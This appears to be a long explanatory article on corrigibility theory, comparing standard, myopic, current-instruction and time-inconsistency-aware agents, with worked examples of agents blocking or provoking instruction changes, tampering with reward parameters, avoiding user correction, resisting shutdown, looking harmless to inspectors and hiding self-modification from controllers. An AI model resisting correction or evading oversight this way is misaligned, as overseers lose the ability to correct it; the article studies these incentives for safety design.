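# Myopic, current-instruction and time-consistent agents and the incentive to shape later instructions

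## Why would an agent that follows instructions try to shape them?

In AI safety research, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, and many agents take their objective from people who may later change it. People set or change what the agent should do through its instruction channel, using means such as commands, ratings, shutdown signals and edits to the code that computes its reward. An agent can sometimes get more reward by interfering with this channel. It might block a change, provoke an order that is easier to satisfy, or manipulate the person who gives the orders. Myopic, current-instruction and time-consistent agents are designed to remove this incentive by changing which future rewards the agent counts or which instruction it uses to evaluate them.

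Researchers say an agent has an incentive to influence something when doing so would raise its score. "Incentive" here refers to the agent's objective and doesn't imply that the agent wants or feels anything.

### Rewards, horizons and a ten-hour job

Most of the theory uses the language of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making sequences of decisions. At each step, the agent is in some state (a description of its situation), takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. The reward function determines the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected total reward. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is called a Markov decision process.

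How much the future counts is a design choice. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from step t as

G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. With γ at 0 the agent is myopic and maximises only the reward of its present step. If the designer knows in advance how many steps there will be, γ can be 1, and every reward up to the end counts in full. The number of steps ahead whose rewards count is the optimisation horizon.

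In practice, people revise an agent's reward function, and the agent's actions may affect whether and how they do, though textbooks treat the function as beyond the agent's reach. It therefore helps to refer to the implemented reward function, meaning the rule that scores the agent at a given moment. This rule may differ from what its designers intend and from the rule that will score the agent later.

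Suppose an agent has ten hours, with γ = 1, and task A gives a reward of 1 per hour. At the end of hour 3, the user will, with probability 0.5, send a message that switches the agent to task B for the remaining seven hours. The agent can work without trying to influence the message. It can also spend hour 1, earning no reward, making sure that the message never arrives or making sure that it does, perhaps by botching task A so that the user loses patience. Like a standard reinforcement learning agent, it maximises the sum of its rewards over the ten hours, with each hour's reward set by the task in force at the time.

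If B pays 2 an hour, waiting yields 3 for the first three hours and then 1.5 an hour on average, or 13.5 in all. Provoking the switch yields nothing in hour 1, 2 over the next two hours and 14 after that, which makes 16. The agent therefore provokes the switch. Other rates of pay for B lead to other choices:

| Pay for task B | Wait | Block the switch | Provoke the switch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
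| 0 an hour | 6.5 | 9 | 2 | block |
| 1 an hour | 10 | 9 | 9 | wait |
| 2 an hour | 13.5 | 9 | 16 | provoke |

The agent blocks the message if B is worth less than 5/7 (about 0.71) an hour and provokes it if B is worth more than 9/7 (about 1.29). Between these thresholds it does neither, because it would lose more from the lost hour than it would gain by interfering. The length of the job also matters. With B at 2 an hour and only four hours in total, waiting yields 4.5 and provoking yields 4. The two are equal at five hours, and provoking is better from six hours on. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) finds the same tendency in a far more general setting: the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate a shutdown button.

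### Neither prevent nor provoke

A designer who sees only the top row of the table might raise the reward for B until the agent stops blocking, overshoot, and end up in the bottom row. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires an agent to avoid both problems. It studies an agent with a shutdown button, since shutdown is the crudest form of correction. The agent's utility function (the quantity it maximises) must make it shut down when somebody presses the button, but must give it no incentive to prevent the press, press the button itself or otherwise cause the press. The paper also asks that the agent build only successors that obey shutdown commands, and that it otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

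Their model has three moments. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses, the agent collects its ordinary utility. If somebody does, it collects a fixed payoff c for shutting down. Now take a manipulative first action that lowers the probability of a press by δ and costs the agent χ in ordinary utility. Write p for the probability of no press without the manipulation, and v for the ordinary utility that the agent gets with it. The manipulation pays whenever

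δ(v − c) > pχ.

For any such action, a low enough c makes the inequality true, and the agent resists shutdown. A matching theorem shows that if c is too high, the agent accepts a loss to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it.

The ten-hour job fits the same inequality. Blocking has δ = 0.5, p = 0.5, χ = 1 and v = 9, and a switch after three hours of honest work is worth 3 + 7b, where b is B's hourly pay. Substituting 3 + 7b for c gives b < 5/7, as before. A payoff that exactly matches what the agent would otherwise get removes both incentives, as in the middle row of the table. Soares and colleagues discuss a general version of this matching, called utility indifference, and later methods that compensate an agent for being changed are based on it.

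Banning one form of interference can leave an agent with an incentive to find another. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) illustrates this on a board of tiles. An agent must reach a target by way of a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the board disables such requests. By default, the agent walks to the target and refuses any request. If the designer bans refusals, the agent first makes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards it for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to trigger more of them. The designer could also penalise pressing the button, but outside a toy world nobody can list every way to stop a signal. Soares and colleagues had a similar worry about penalties for deception, because the agent still gains by finding a method that the penalty's definition misses. They wanted a system with no incentive to look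 for such a method. "Corrigible" has roughly come to mean having no incentive to prevent or avoid changes sent through the designated instruction channel. That the agent must not provoke changes is a separate requirement, and a design can meet one and fail the other.

Thornley's theorems suggest that the problem is general. According to the first, as restated in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the shutdown button is not pressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button. The proof needs six assumptions. Most are familiar from decision theory, such as transitive preferences and planning by backward induction, in which the agent predicts its own later choices and works back from them. The most questionable assumption is that the agent cares only about the results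 of its actions and is indifferent to tampering as such. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption. The theorem would not apply to an agent that disvalued tampering in itself, but designing one would require defining tampering, which was also the difficulty with penalties.

Thorstad is also sceptical of the wider use of these arguments. An agent's final goals may include human welfare, so it does not follow that self-preservation takes priority whenever it serves some goal. Thorstad also entirely drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. That seems right for emergencies, but it doesn't address the agent that botches task A to get a task with a higher reward.

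Evidence from present-day language models is milder. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) sent stop requests to seven models in the middle of software tasks. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the setting, and reached 11.7% for one model. Some of the refusals cited unfinished work.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

The sums above need numbers that a designer seldom has. Without them, a designer can still draw some conclusions from the structure of a causal influence diagram, which is a graph with square nodes for the agent's decisions, diamond nodes for its rewards and round nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that the node it points to may depend causally on the node it comes from.

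*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to show when an agent may have an instrumental control incentive (control incentive for short) on a variable X. An agent has this incentive if, under every optimal policy, its choice could change expected reward through its effect on X alone. The paper proves that a diagram admits a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a reward.

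Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. A causal path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by making its user more emotional or more predictable. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. No path to the reward then runs through the user's actual opinions, provided the model captures what the user would have clicked on before the earlier posts had their effect.

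If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent cannot change X, and if no path leads from X to a reward, changing X gains it nothing. In either case the agent has no incentive to change X, whatever numbers are used in the diagram. When a path does run from the decision through X to a reward, the theorem guarantees only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive, because an arrow marks a possible dependence that may not exist in the actual relationship.

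In the ten-hour job, a path runs from the choice in hour 1, through the switch, to the pay in the last seven hours. If B pays 1 an hour, the path is still there, but the agent has no control incentive on the switch because both tasks pay the same. If B pays 1.2, the agent has an incentive, but it is too weak to justify giving up an hour's pay, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The analysis also depends on the designer having drawn the right arrows. A recommender with nothing to gain from changing opinions may still change them as a side effect, so the absence of an incentive doesn't guarantee the absence of influence. The proof covers only diagrams with a single decision, but this is less restrictive than it sounds because one can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

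### Rocks and diamonds

A standard test case for these ideas comes from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. It is a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from tile to tile, pushing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Two parameters make up the implemented reward function, and at each step the agent receives

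R = θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter has its own tile and flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. There is also a user tile, and when the agent visits it, the user sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks instead of diamonds. The designers hope the agent will visit the user tile, accept the correction, and stay off the parameter tiles.

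An optimal standard agent instead sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. From the faulty starting values, it can do this by stepping on the diamond parameter, which changes its instruction to one that gives more reward, and by staying away from the user to avoid a correction.

In the diagram for this world, one path runs from the agent's action through the next state of the board to the reward, which is how the designers want the agent to earn reward. Another runs from the action through the next reward parameters to the reward. Because of this second path, Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard agent *may* gain by tampering with its reward function, but not that it always will. If the function already gave the maximum reward in every state, for example, the agent would gain nothing by tampering.

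That result concerns what an optimal agent would do. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained agents in an earlier version of the world, which had no user tile and let the agent change the rules by pushing words around the board. The reward function was correct at the start, but rocks outnumbered diamonds. The standard agent soon learned to push the reward word and gather rocks. It seemed to do better than an agent that scored its plans by the current reward function when measured by reward collected, but did much worse when measured by diamonds.

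### Ways to remove the gain

That alternative is a type of current-instruction agent, which scores all future outcomes by the instruction it has now. Some of these agents take into account that their objective may change later, while others plan as if it will stay the same. In uninfluenceable learning, the agent treats instructions as evidence about what people want, and its actions cannot change which objective it should expect to learn. Myopic agents maximise only the reward of the present step. In one version, which Hudson summarises, a human's prediction of long-run value makes up for the agent's lack of foresight. When people's preferences change over time, a designer also has to decide which moment's preferences the agent should serve. Hudson's own proposal rewards the agent at each step as though it had refused every change to its goal, and adds a small bonus for accepting a change.

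## What does an agent do if it judges its plans by the instruction it has now?

A current-instruction agent uses its present reward function even to score what it expects to happen after somebody has replaced that function. The idea comes from research on programs that modify themselves. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, once it has proved that the rewrite will bring more utility than leaving the code as it is. The proof must measure utility with the current function, even when the rewrite would replace that function. If the program instead judged each candidate function by the candidate's own scores, it would choose one that gives everything the top score.

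### Scoring the future with today's reward function

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply this rule to reinforcement learning. Write S(t) for the state at step t and Θ(t) for the reward parameters in force at that step, such as the two numbers that set the rewards for rocks and diamonds in the gridworld. At step k, with m as the last step, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

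R(S(k+1); Θ(k+1)) + R(S(k+2); Θ(k+2)) + … + R(S(m); Θ(m)).

A current-instruction agent maximises the expected value of

R(S(k+1); Θ(k)) + R(S(k+2); Θ(k)) + … + R(S(m); Θ(k)).

A standard agent and a current-instruction agent differ only in the parameters they use to calculate their totals. A standard agent can raise its total by changing the later parameters. A current-instruction agent uses Θ(k) in every term, which is already set when it acts, so later installing a function that assigns higher values would not raise its total.

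In the ten-hour job with task B worth 2 an hour, a standard agent gets 16 by provoking the switch. A current-instruction agent that starts on task A scores the same plan at 2, because it counts only the two hours of A that it completes before the switch. B's hourly reward doesn't affect this score, so no increase in it, however large, gives the agent a reason to provoke the switch.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, illustrate the difference with a chess program that submits its moves through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command, instead of a move, that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. They call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, and they prove that issuing the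 command is optimal for such an agent. With discount factor γ, the command secures a total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible (100 if γ is 0.99), however badly the program then plays. If the program instead scores the future by its present utility function and predicts the command's effects, it leaves the function alone because it expects that its successor would have no reason to play well and would win less often.

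The paper's main theorem generalises the second case. It applies to an agent that scores the future by its current utility function, correctly predicts how self-modification will affect its later behaviour, and starts with an optimal policy. Every policy such an agent later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by it. The later theorem holds however the agent chooses between equally good options.

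Judging plans by the current instruction removes the gain from replacing the reward function, but an agent can still gain by feeding that function false information. The chess program's utility function returns the reward that arrives through the interface, so the program could gain by altering the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

### Plans that a later self abandons

The agent's objective at step k uses Θ(k), and its objective at the next step uses Θ(k+1). If these differ, the agent's plans may differ too. In the gridworld, a current-instruction agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area. If its reward function then changes to favour diamonds, it will push the rocks out again to make room. Each decision is right by the reward function the agent has at the time, but the effort of moving the rocks is wasted. This behaviour is time-inconsistent,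 meaning that the agent later abandons a plan it earlier preferred.

Economists have studied broken plans since the 1950s. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period and chooses the plan that looks best today. Strotz concluded that a person who is free to reconsider the plan generally won't keep to it, even if nothing unexpected happens. People weight a future pleasure partly by how far away it is, and the weights shift as the date approaches.

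Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an agent that divides the value of a payment by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until the payment arrives. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will have to choose between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

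Strotz proved that when weights depend on distance in time, a person avoids such reversals only if the weight falls by the same proportion in every period, as it does with a constant discount factor. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so somebody who decided in 1956 how to divide consumption between the two years will confirm the decision a year later.

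Some people whose weights follow any other pattern don't notice the problem, and keep making plans and dropping them. Strotz calls them spendthrifts, and later economists call them naive. Those who foresee the problem, later called sophisticated, may precommit by removing options from their later selves or attaching penalties to those options. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, at the cost of some interest. If sophisticated planners can't precommit, they can still choose the best plan among those their later selves will actually carry out, which Strotz calls consistent planning.

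Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the theory to agents whose way of discounting may itself change with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent will stick to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

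To be time-consistent, an agent may later scale all its reward weights up or down together, but it must keep their ratios the same. An agent that counts every reward up to a fixed retirement date meets this condition, but one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead does not, because its horizon keeps moving. For this reason, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give their agents a fixed lifetime in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*.

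An agent that fails the test can end up with no reward at all. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can move right, which earns nothing, or move up and collect a reward. The reward for moving up is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one prefers 2/3 next time to 1/2 now, so it moves right. At the second step it prefers 3/4 next time to 2/3 now, so it moves right again, and it continues this way forever without collecting anything. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 values the first three options at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6075 from the start, and the fourth at only 0.583. It moves right twice, takes 3/4, and has no reason to change its plan on the way. Small departures from the rule, such as rounding errors in a discount factor, do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter show this by bounding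 the loss, measured by the weights the agent starts with, using the sum of the differences between the weights used at different times.

In these theories, the weights given to different times change while the rewards stay the same. A new instruction changes what earns reward, but similar reasoning applies. If the new reward function doubles every reward, the old plan is still the best, but if it ranks outcomes differently, as when diamonds replace rocks, the later self will usually have a different plan.

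### Planning around a later self

An agent that knows its objective will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with two selves. The first can move down and collect a reward of 4 immediately, or move right and collect 1. If it moves right, the second self chooses either 3 immediately or 1 followed by 3. The first self weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, while the second weights rewards at the last two steps by 3 and 1.

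| Course of action | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move down | 4 | 8 | no choice to make |
| Move right, then take 3 immediately | 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Move right, then take 1 and wait for 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive first self moves right, hoping to get 9. The second self then takes the 3, an outcome worth 5 by the first self's standard. A sophisticated first self works backwards from the second self's choice, sees that it can't get 9, and moves down for 8. It would also give up as much as 1 in value to bind the second self to the first self's plan.

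An agent that reasons this way at every step follows what game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no single self can gain by deviating while the others keep to it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy always exists under mild conditions, but there can be several, and some may be better than others. The agent that moved right forever has two: moving up at every odd-numbered step, which yields 1/2, and moving up at every even-numbered step, which yields 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to avoid time-inconsistent discounting. The agent must also know exactly what all its later selves will want.

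A person can restrict what a later self does but can seldom decide what it will want, while a machine might be able to do both. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that their agent could rewrite its discounting rule on Monday so that it divides by 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, as they were on Monday, and the agent waits as planned. If it couldn't edit its preferences, it might instead limit its later self's intelligence, resources or information. Miller and Yampolskiy also describe an agent that delays the edit while people still control it, to avoid revealing that it can change its preferences.

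Strotz thought people don't precommit more often because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they accept some loss to keep their options open. This uncertainty is probably a much weaker reason for a current-instruction agent not to precommit. The agent gives no weight to what it may want later, and keeping its reward function fixed doesn't limit its ability to respond to new opportunities.

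### Why the agent protects its present instruction

A TI-considering agent is a current-instruction agent that takes its own time-inconsistency into account (TI stands for time-inconsistency). It corresponds to the economists' sophisticated planner. Everitt and colleagues draw its situation as a diagram with a separate decision-maker for each step, and trace one path through it:

A(1) → Θ(2) → A(2) → S(3) → R(3).

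The agent's first action A(1) can affect the reward parameters Θ(2), for example by bringing the agent near the user or keeping it away. Its second self will choose the action A(2) that does best under Θ(2), and A(2) helps determine the state S(3). The first self scores S(3) with its own parameters, Θ(1), which gives the reward R(3). The first self can therefore control what the second self does by controlling Θ(2). If Θ(2) is the same as Θ(1), the second self will do what the first self would have done in its place.

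Omohundro (2009) had made the same argument informally in *AGI-08 Talk*. A sufficiently capable system will try to preserve its utility function, since a future self with different goals would serve its present goals badly. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Philosophers now discuss the argument as part of instrumental convergence, the idea that some goals are useful for achieving almost any other goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists preserving one's final goals among the usual candidates for such useful goals, and adds that a rational paperclip maximiser would by default try to prevent tampering with its goals.

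*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. According to the paper, an agent that abandons a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but the agent no longer has that goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has and never acts irrationally. This seems fair as a point about rationality in general, and the hedonistic chess program could illustrate it, since its well-defined objective leads it to abandon its interest in chess. But the objection has little force against a TI-considering agent, because at step k that agent adds up rewards under Θ(k) all the way to step m, whatever its later selves may care about. It wants to preserve the instruction because it scores plans this way and accurately foresees the consequences.

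Thorstad objects that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve the rest. This objection also matters less here, because a single function already combines everything a TI-considering agent takes into account. Whether protecting that function is worth what the agent must give up still depends on the case.

### What Claim 2 assumes

Everitt and colleagues state in their Claim 2 that, under three assumptions, the only reason a TI-considering agent may have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. "Preserve" is slightly loose here, because the agent can accept a new function as long as every policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one. For example, it can accept an update that doubles all rewards, or one that only breaks ties between plans it already considered equally good.

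The reward function must first be private, meaning it has no direct effect on the state of the world. This condition fails if others can read the function. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds to its utility function a preference for retaliating, even when this harms the agent itself, and then shows the function to a rival. The rival backs off, and the agent achieves its original goals better than if it had left the function alone. Everitt and colleagues mention a friendlier version in which the agent edits its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Storage space can also matter, because an agent with a very large utility function might delete parts it expects never to use.

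The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that once the agent knows the present state and its own action, the history of its reward functions must not help it predict what happens next. Suppose that in the ten-hour job the user tends to switch to task B when the equipment for task A is about to break down. The switch message then contains information useful for A, so an agent working on A might have a reason to let it through. The agent might even tamper with its own reward function just to see how the user reacts.

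The last assumption is that rewards are state-based, meaning that the reward for a given step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function the agent has by then. Omohundro describes a utility function that breaks this assumption because it counts the time during which the agent's stored utility function equals zero. The best way for the agent to maximise it is to overwrite the stored function with zero. Designers could also break the assumption unintentionally by giving the agent a bonus for each update it receives, which would give it an incentive to attract updates.

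If one of these assumptions fails, the agent still has its reason to preserve the function but may also have reasons to change it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions will hold only partly in many settings, and suggest judging case by case.

Claim 2 also covers only the agent's influence on the reward function. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies. The brother in charge knows his successor will have other favourites. He can put the estate into an irrevocable trust, or he can give his own favourites extra while he still can. Preserving the reward function is like setting up the trust. An agent that can't stop an update can still take the second option, by getting as much done as possible under the old instruction and making it hard to undo. In the gridworld the agent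 can push rocks but can't pull them, so a rock in a corner of the goal area will stay there whatever the next reward function rewards.

### Rocks, and nine hours of task A

In the gridworld, where the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, an optimal TI-considering agent gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the two parameter tiles. If it flipped the diamond parameter, as a standard agent does, its later selves would bring diamonds to the goal area, and its current reward function subtracts 1 for each diamond there. Visiting the user would be even worse by that function, because its later selves would also remove the rocks. The agent therefore doesn't rewrite its own instruction, but it still avoids being corrected.

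Everitt, Filan and colleagues list the same problem among the weaknesses of the agents in their theorem. If the designers specified the first utility function wrongly and try to change it, the agent will resist. Some designs let the utility function change as the agent learns what people want, and an agent that scores the future by its present function would have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It might also switch off any built-in tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

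A designer might build a TI-considering agent by accident. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that this may happen with some variants of SARSA, a common learning algorithm that estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next.

In the ten-hour job, a TI-considering agent on task A counts only hours of A. Whatever the reward for B, it faces the same choice as a standard agent that gets no reward for B. Leaving the channel alone scores 6.5 and blocking the message scores 9, so it blocks the message. A designer can therefore no longer use the reward for B to balance the agent between blocking the message and provoking it.

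The incentive is also quite strong. If the switch has probability q, leaving the channel alone yields an average of 10 − 7q hours of A, so blocking is better whenever q is above 1/7, or about 14%. At the original 50%, the agent would give up all three hours before the message was due to block the channel, since the remaining seven hours of A are still more than the 6.5 it would expect otherwise. A TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if its present objective would govern all its later actions, would expect ten hours of A from leaving the channel alone, so it would see no benefit in blocking.

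The TI-considering agent therefore meets only one of the two demands that Soares and colleagues made of a shutdown button. It won't provoke a change of task, but it will prevent one. Requiring an agent's future behaviour to be consistent with its present instruction gives it a reason to protect that instruction, and the protection works just as well against the agent's own designers as against accidents and saboteurs. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice of design depends on whether it matters more that the agent guards its reward function against accidents or that the user can change it.

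## Can an agent be built to ignore that its instructions will change?

A TI-considering agent protects its instruction because it foresees what it would later do under a different one. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its instruction will never change. When a new instruction arrives, it adopts the new objective and makes a new plan, again assuming that the instruction will never change.

### How the incentive disappears

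Everitt and colleagues describe the procedure in their work on reward tampering. At step k, the agent considers every policy it could follow until the last step m. For each one, it predicts the states that would result if it kept to that policy, and adds up the rewards that Θ(k) assigns to them. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest total. This agent can be simpler to program than a TI-considering agent because it doesn't have to predict changes to its reward parameters or what its later selves would do.

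The incentive to protect the instruction came from the path A(1) → Θ(2) → A(2) → S(3) → R(3). A TI-ignoring agent forecasts that its first self will pick A(2) using Θ(1), so its forecast has no arrow from Θ(2) to A(2) and no path from the later instruction to any reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude, in their Claim 3, that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental reason to influence its reward function if the function is private and state-based. This holds without the third assumption behind Claim 2, that the function is uninformative. The agent plans as if it would never see its later reward functions, so a switch message that warns of a breakdown has no value in its plans.

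In the ten-hour job, a TI-ignoring agent on task A expects 10 from simply working and 9 from either blocking or provoking the switch, since it predicts that either would take an hour and change nothing else. Neither the pay for B nor the probability of the switch affects these numbers. The agent therefore works, and moves to task B if the message comes. This meets both demands that Soares and colleagues made of a shutdown button, because the agent neither prevents the change nor causes it.

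A small change to the job shows why the reward function has to be private. Suppose a warehouse computer reads the agent's instruction and removes the materials for A as soon as the instruction changes to B. The agent still plans to continue with A, but it now foresees a 50% chance of having nothing to work on after hour 3. Working is worth 6.5 again and blocking is worth 9, so it blocks the message. A similar problem would arise if the user removed the materials in person before sending the message, because the agent would gain by changing the user's mind. The agent ignores only the effect of a change on its own later choices, so it may have a reason to resist a correction that also affects the world in other ways.

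In the gridworld, an optimal TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. This is partly luck, because the quick way to the rocks leads past the user, who corrects the reward function. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting tile, and a wall stands to the right. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and might gather rocks until the end.

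### Safely interruptible agents

The idea comes from research on interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The rewards correctly reflect that carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying now earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the shutdowns unintentionally teach the robot to stay inside and do the less important job.

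Learning agents can pick up such habits in practice. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) compares two methods on a landing task in which a supervisor steps in when the vertical speed is wrong. Both learned to avoid interventions, but one did so by never landing.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy rather than an event in its environment. During an interruption, the agent follows a policy its operators chose, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the policy it learns approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

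Maximising actual reward can violate this condition. In one of their examples, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can get a reward of 0.9 a step by staying where it is. It can also get 1 by moving to another state, where an operator may force it to take an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If at least half the attempted interruptions take effect, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that accounts for interruptions stays where it is and is never interrupted.

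Whether an agent learns this evasion depends on a detail of its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it received, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. SARSA uses the same formula with the action the agent actually takes next in place of the maximum. If an operator forces that action, the loss feeds back into SARSA's estimates, whereas Q-learning still assumes it will be free to choose the best action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and SARSA is not. They repair SARSA by updating it with an action drawn from its own policy, even when an operator has imposed a different one.

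They also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could run such an agent, but they offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown.

The proofs require that some presses of the button have no effect, because an agent that operators always stop in certain situations may never learn what it would have gained there. The share of these presses shrinks over time. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it is 1/log t after t steps, or about 7% after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether it could shrink faster.

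### Which learning rules ignore interference?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the theory from interruptions to anything that can change an agent's chosen action before the agent carries it out. They define a modified-action Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process with an added function P(a | π, s) that gives the probability that an agent with policy π carries out action a in state s. They call the agent's learned policy its virtual policy and its behaviour after modification its empirical policy. The function can represent a safety filter, a human supervisor, a damaged motor or random exploration. Because it takes the whole policy as input, it can also represent an overseer who inspects how the agent would behave in other states before letting it proceed.

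An agent can escape modification of its actions by steering towards states where the modification is weaker, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. It can also shape its policy so that the modification isn't triggered, for example by looking harmless to an inspector. Langlois and Everitt ask which of these an agent has an incentive to do under four common objectives. The four objectives lead to the same optimal behaviour in an ordinary decision process, but to different behaviour when something modifies the agent's actions.

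| Objective | What it assumes about the next action | Incentive to steer away from modification | Incentive to shape the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | nothing; only total reward counts | yes | yes |
| Bellman optimality | the agent takes the best one available | no | no |
| Virtual policy value | the agent takes the one its policy picks | no | no |
| Empirical policy value | the agent takes the one that modification leaves it with | yes | no |

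Reward maximisation compares whole policies by the reward they actually collect, as evolution strategies do, so it accounts for every effect of the modification. The equations for Bellman optimality, the condition that Q-learning aims to satisfy, contain the rewards, the transitions between states and a maximum over actions, but not the modification function. Their solution is therefore the best policy for a world without modification, even though the agent learned in a world with it. The proof takes only a few lines, and Langlois and Everitt count the result among their most significant.

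The two remaining objectives are versions of SARSA. Virtual SARSA updates its estimates with an action sampled from its own policy and reaches the same result as Q-learning. Empirical SARSA uses the action that was carried out, so it accounts for interference at later steps but not at the current one. It may have no stable solution. In one example, a supervisor replaces action 3 only if the policy always chooses it. If the policy doesn't always choose it, action 3 looks best, so the agent should always choose it. Once it does, the value of action 3 falls to −0.8, and action 1, which has a value of 2, looks better.

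How an algorithm responds to interference depends on which next action its learning rule assumes. Leike and colleagues had earlier seen SARSA respond to interference while Q-learning ignored it. They suspected that this was because SARSA is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning is off-policy and can learn about one policy while following another. However, virtual SARSA is on-policy and ignores interference, like Q-learning. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies are also on-policy, and they respond to interference in two different ways.

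The convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate estimate for every combination of state and action and try each one infinitely often. The usual way of exploring, acting at random now and then, doesn't guarantee this because a supervisor can override the random actions too.

### A simulated inspection, an off switch and a bottle of whisky

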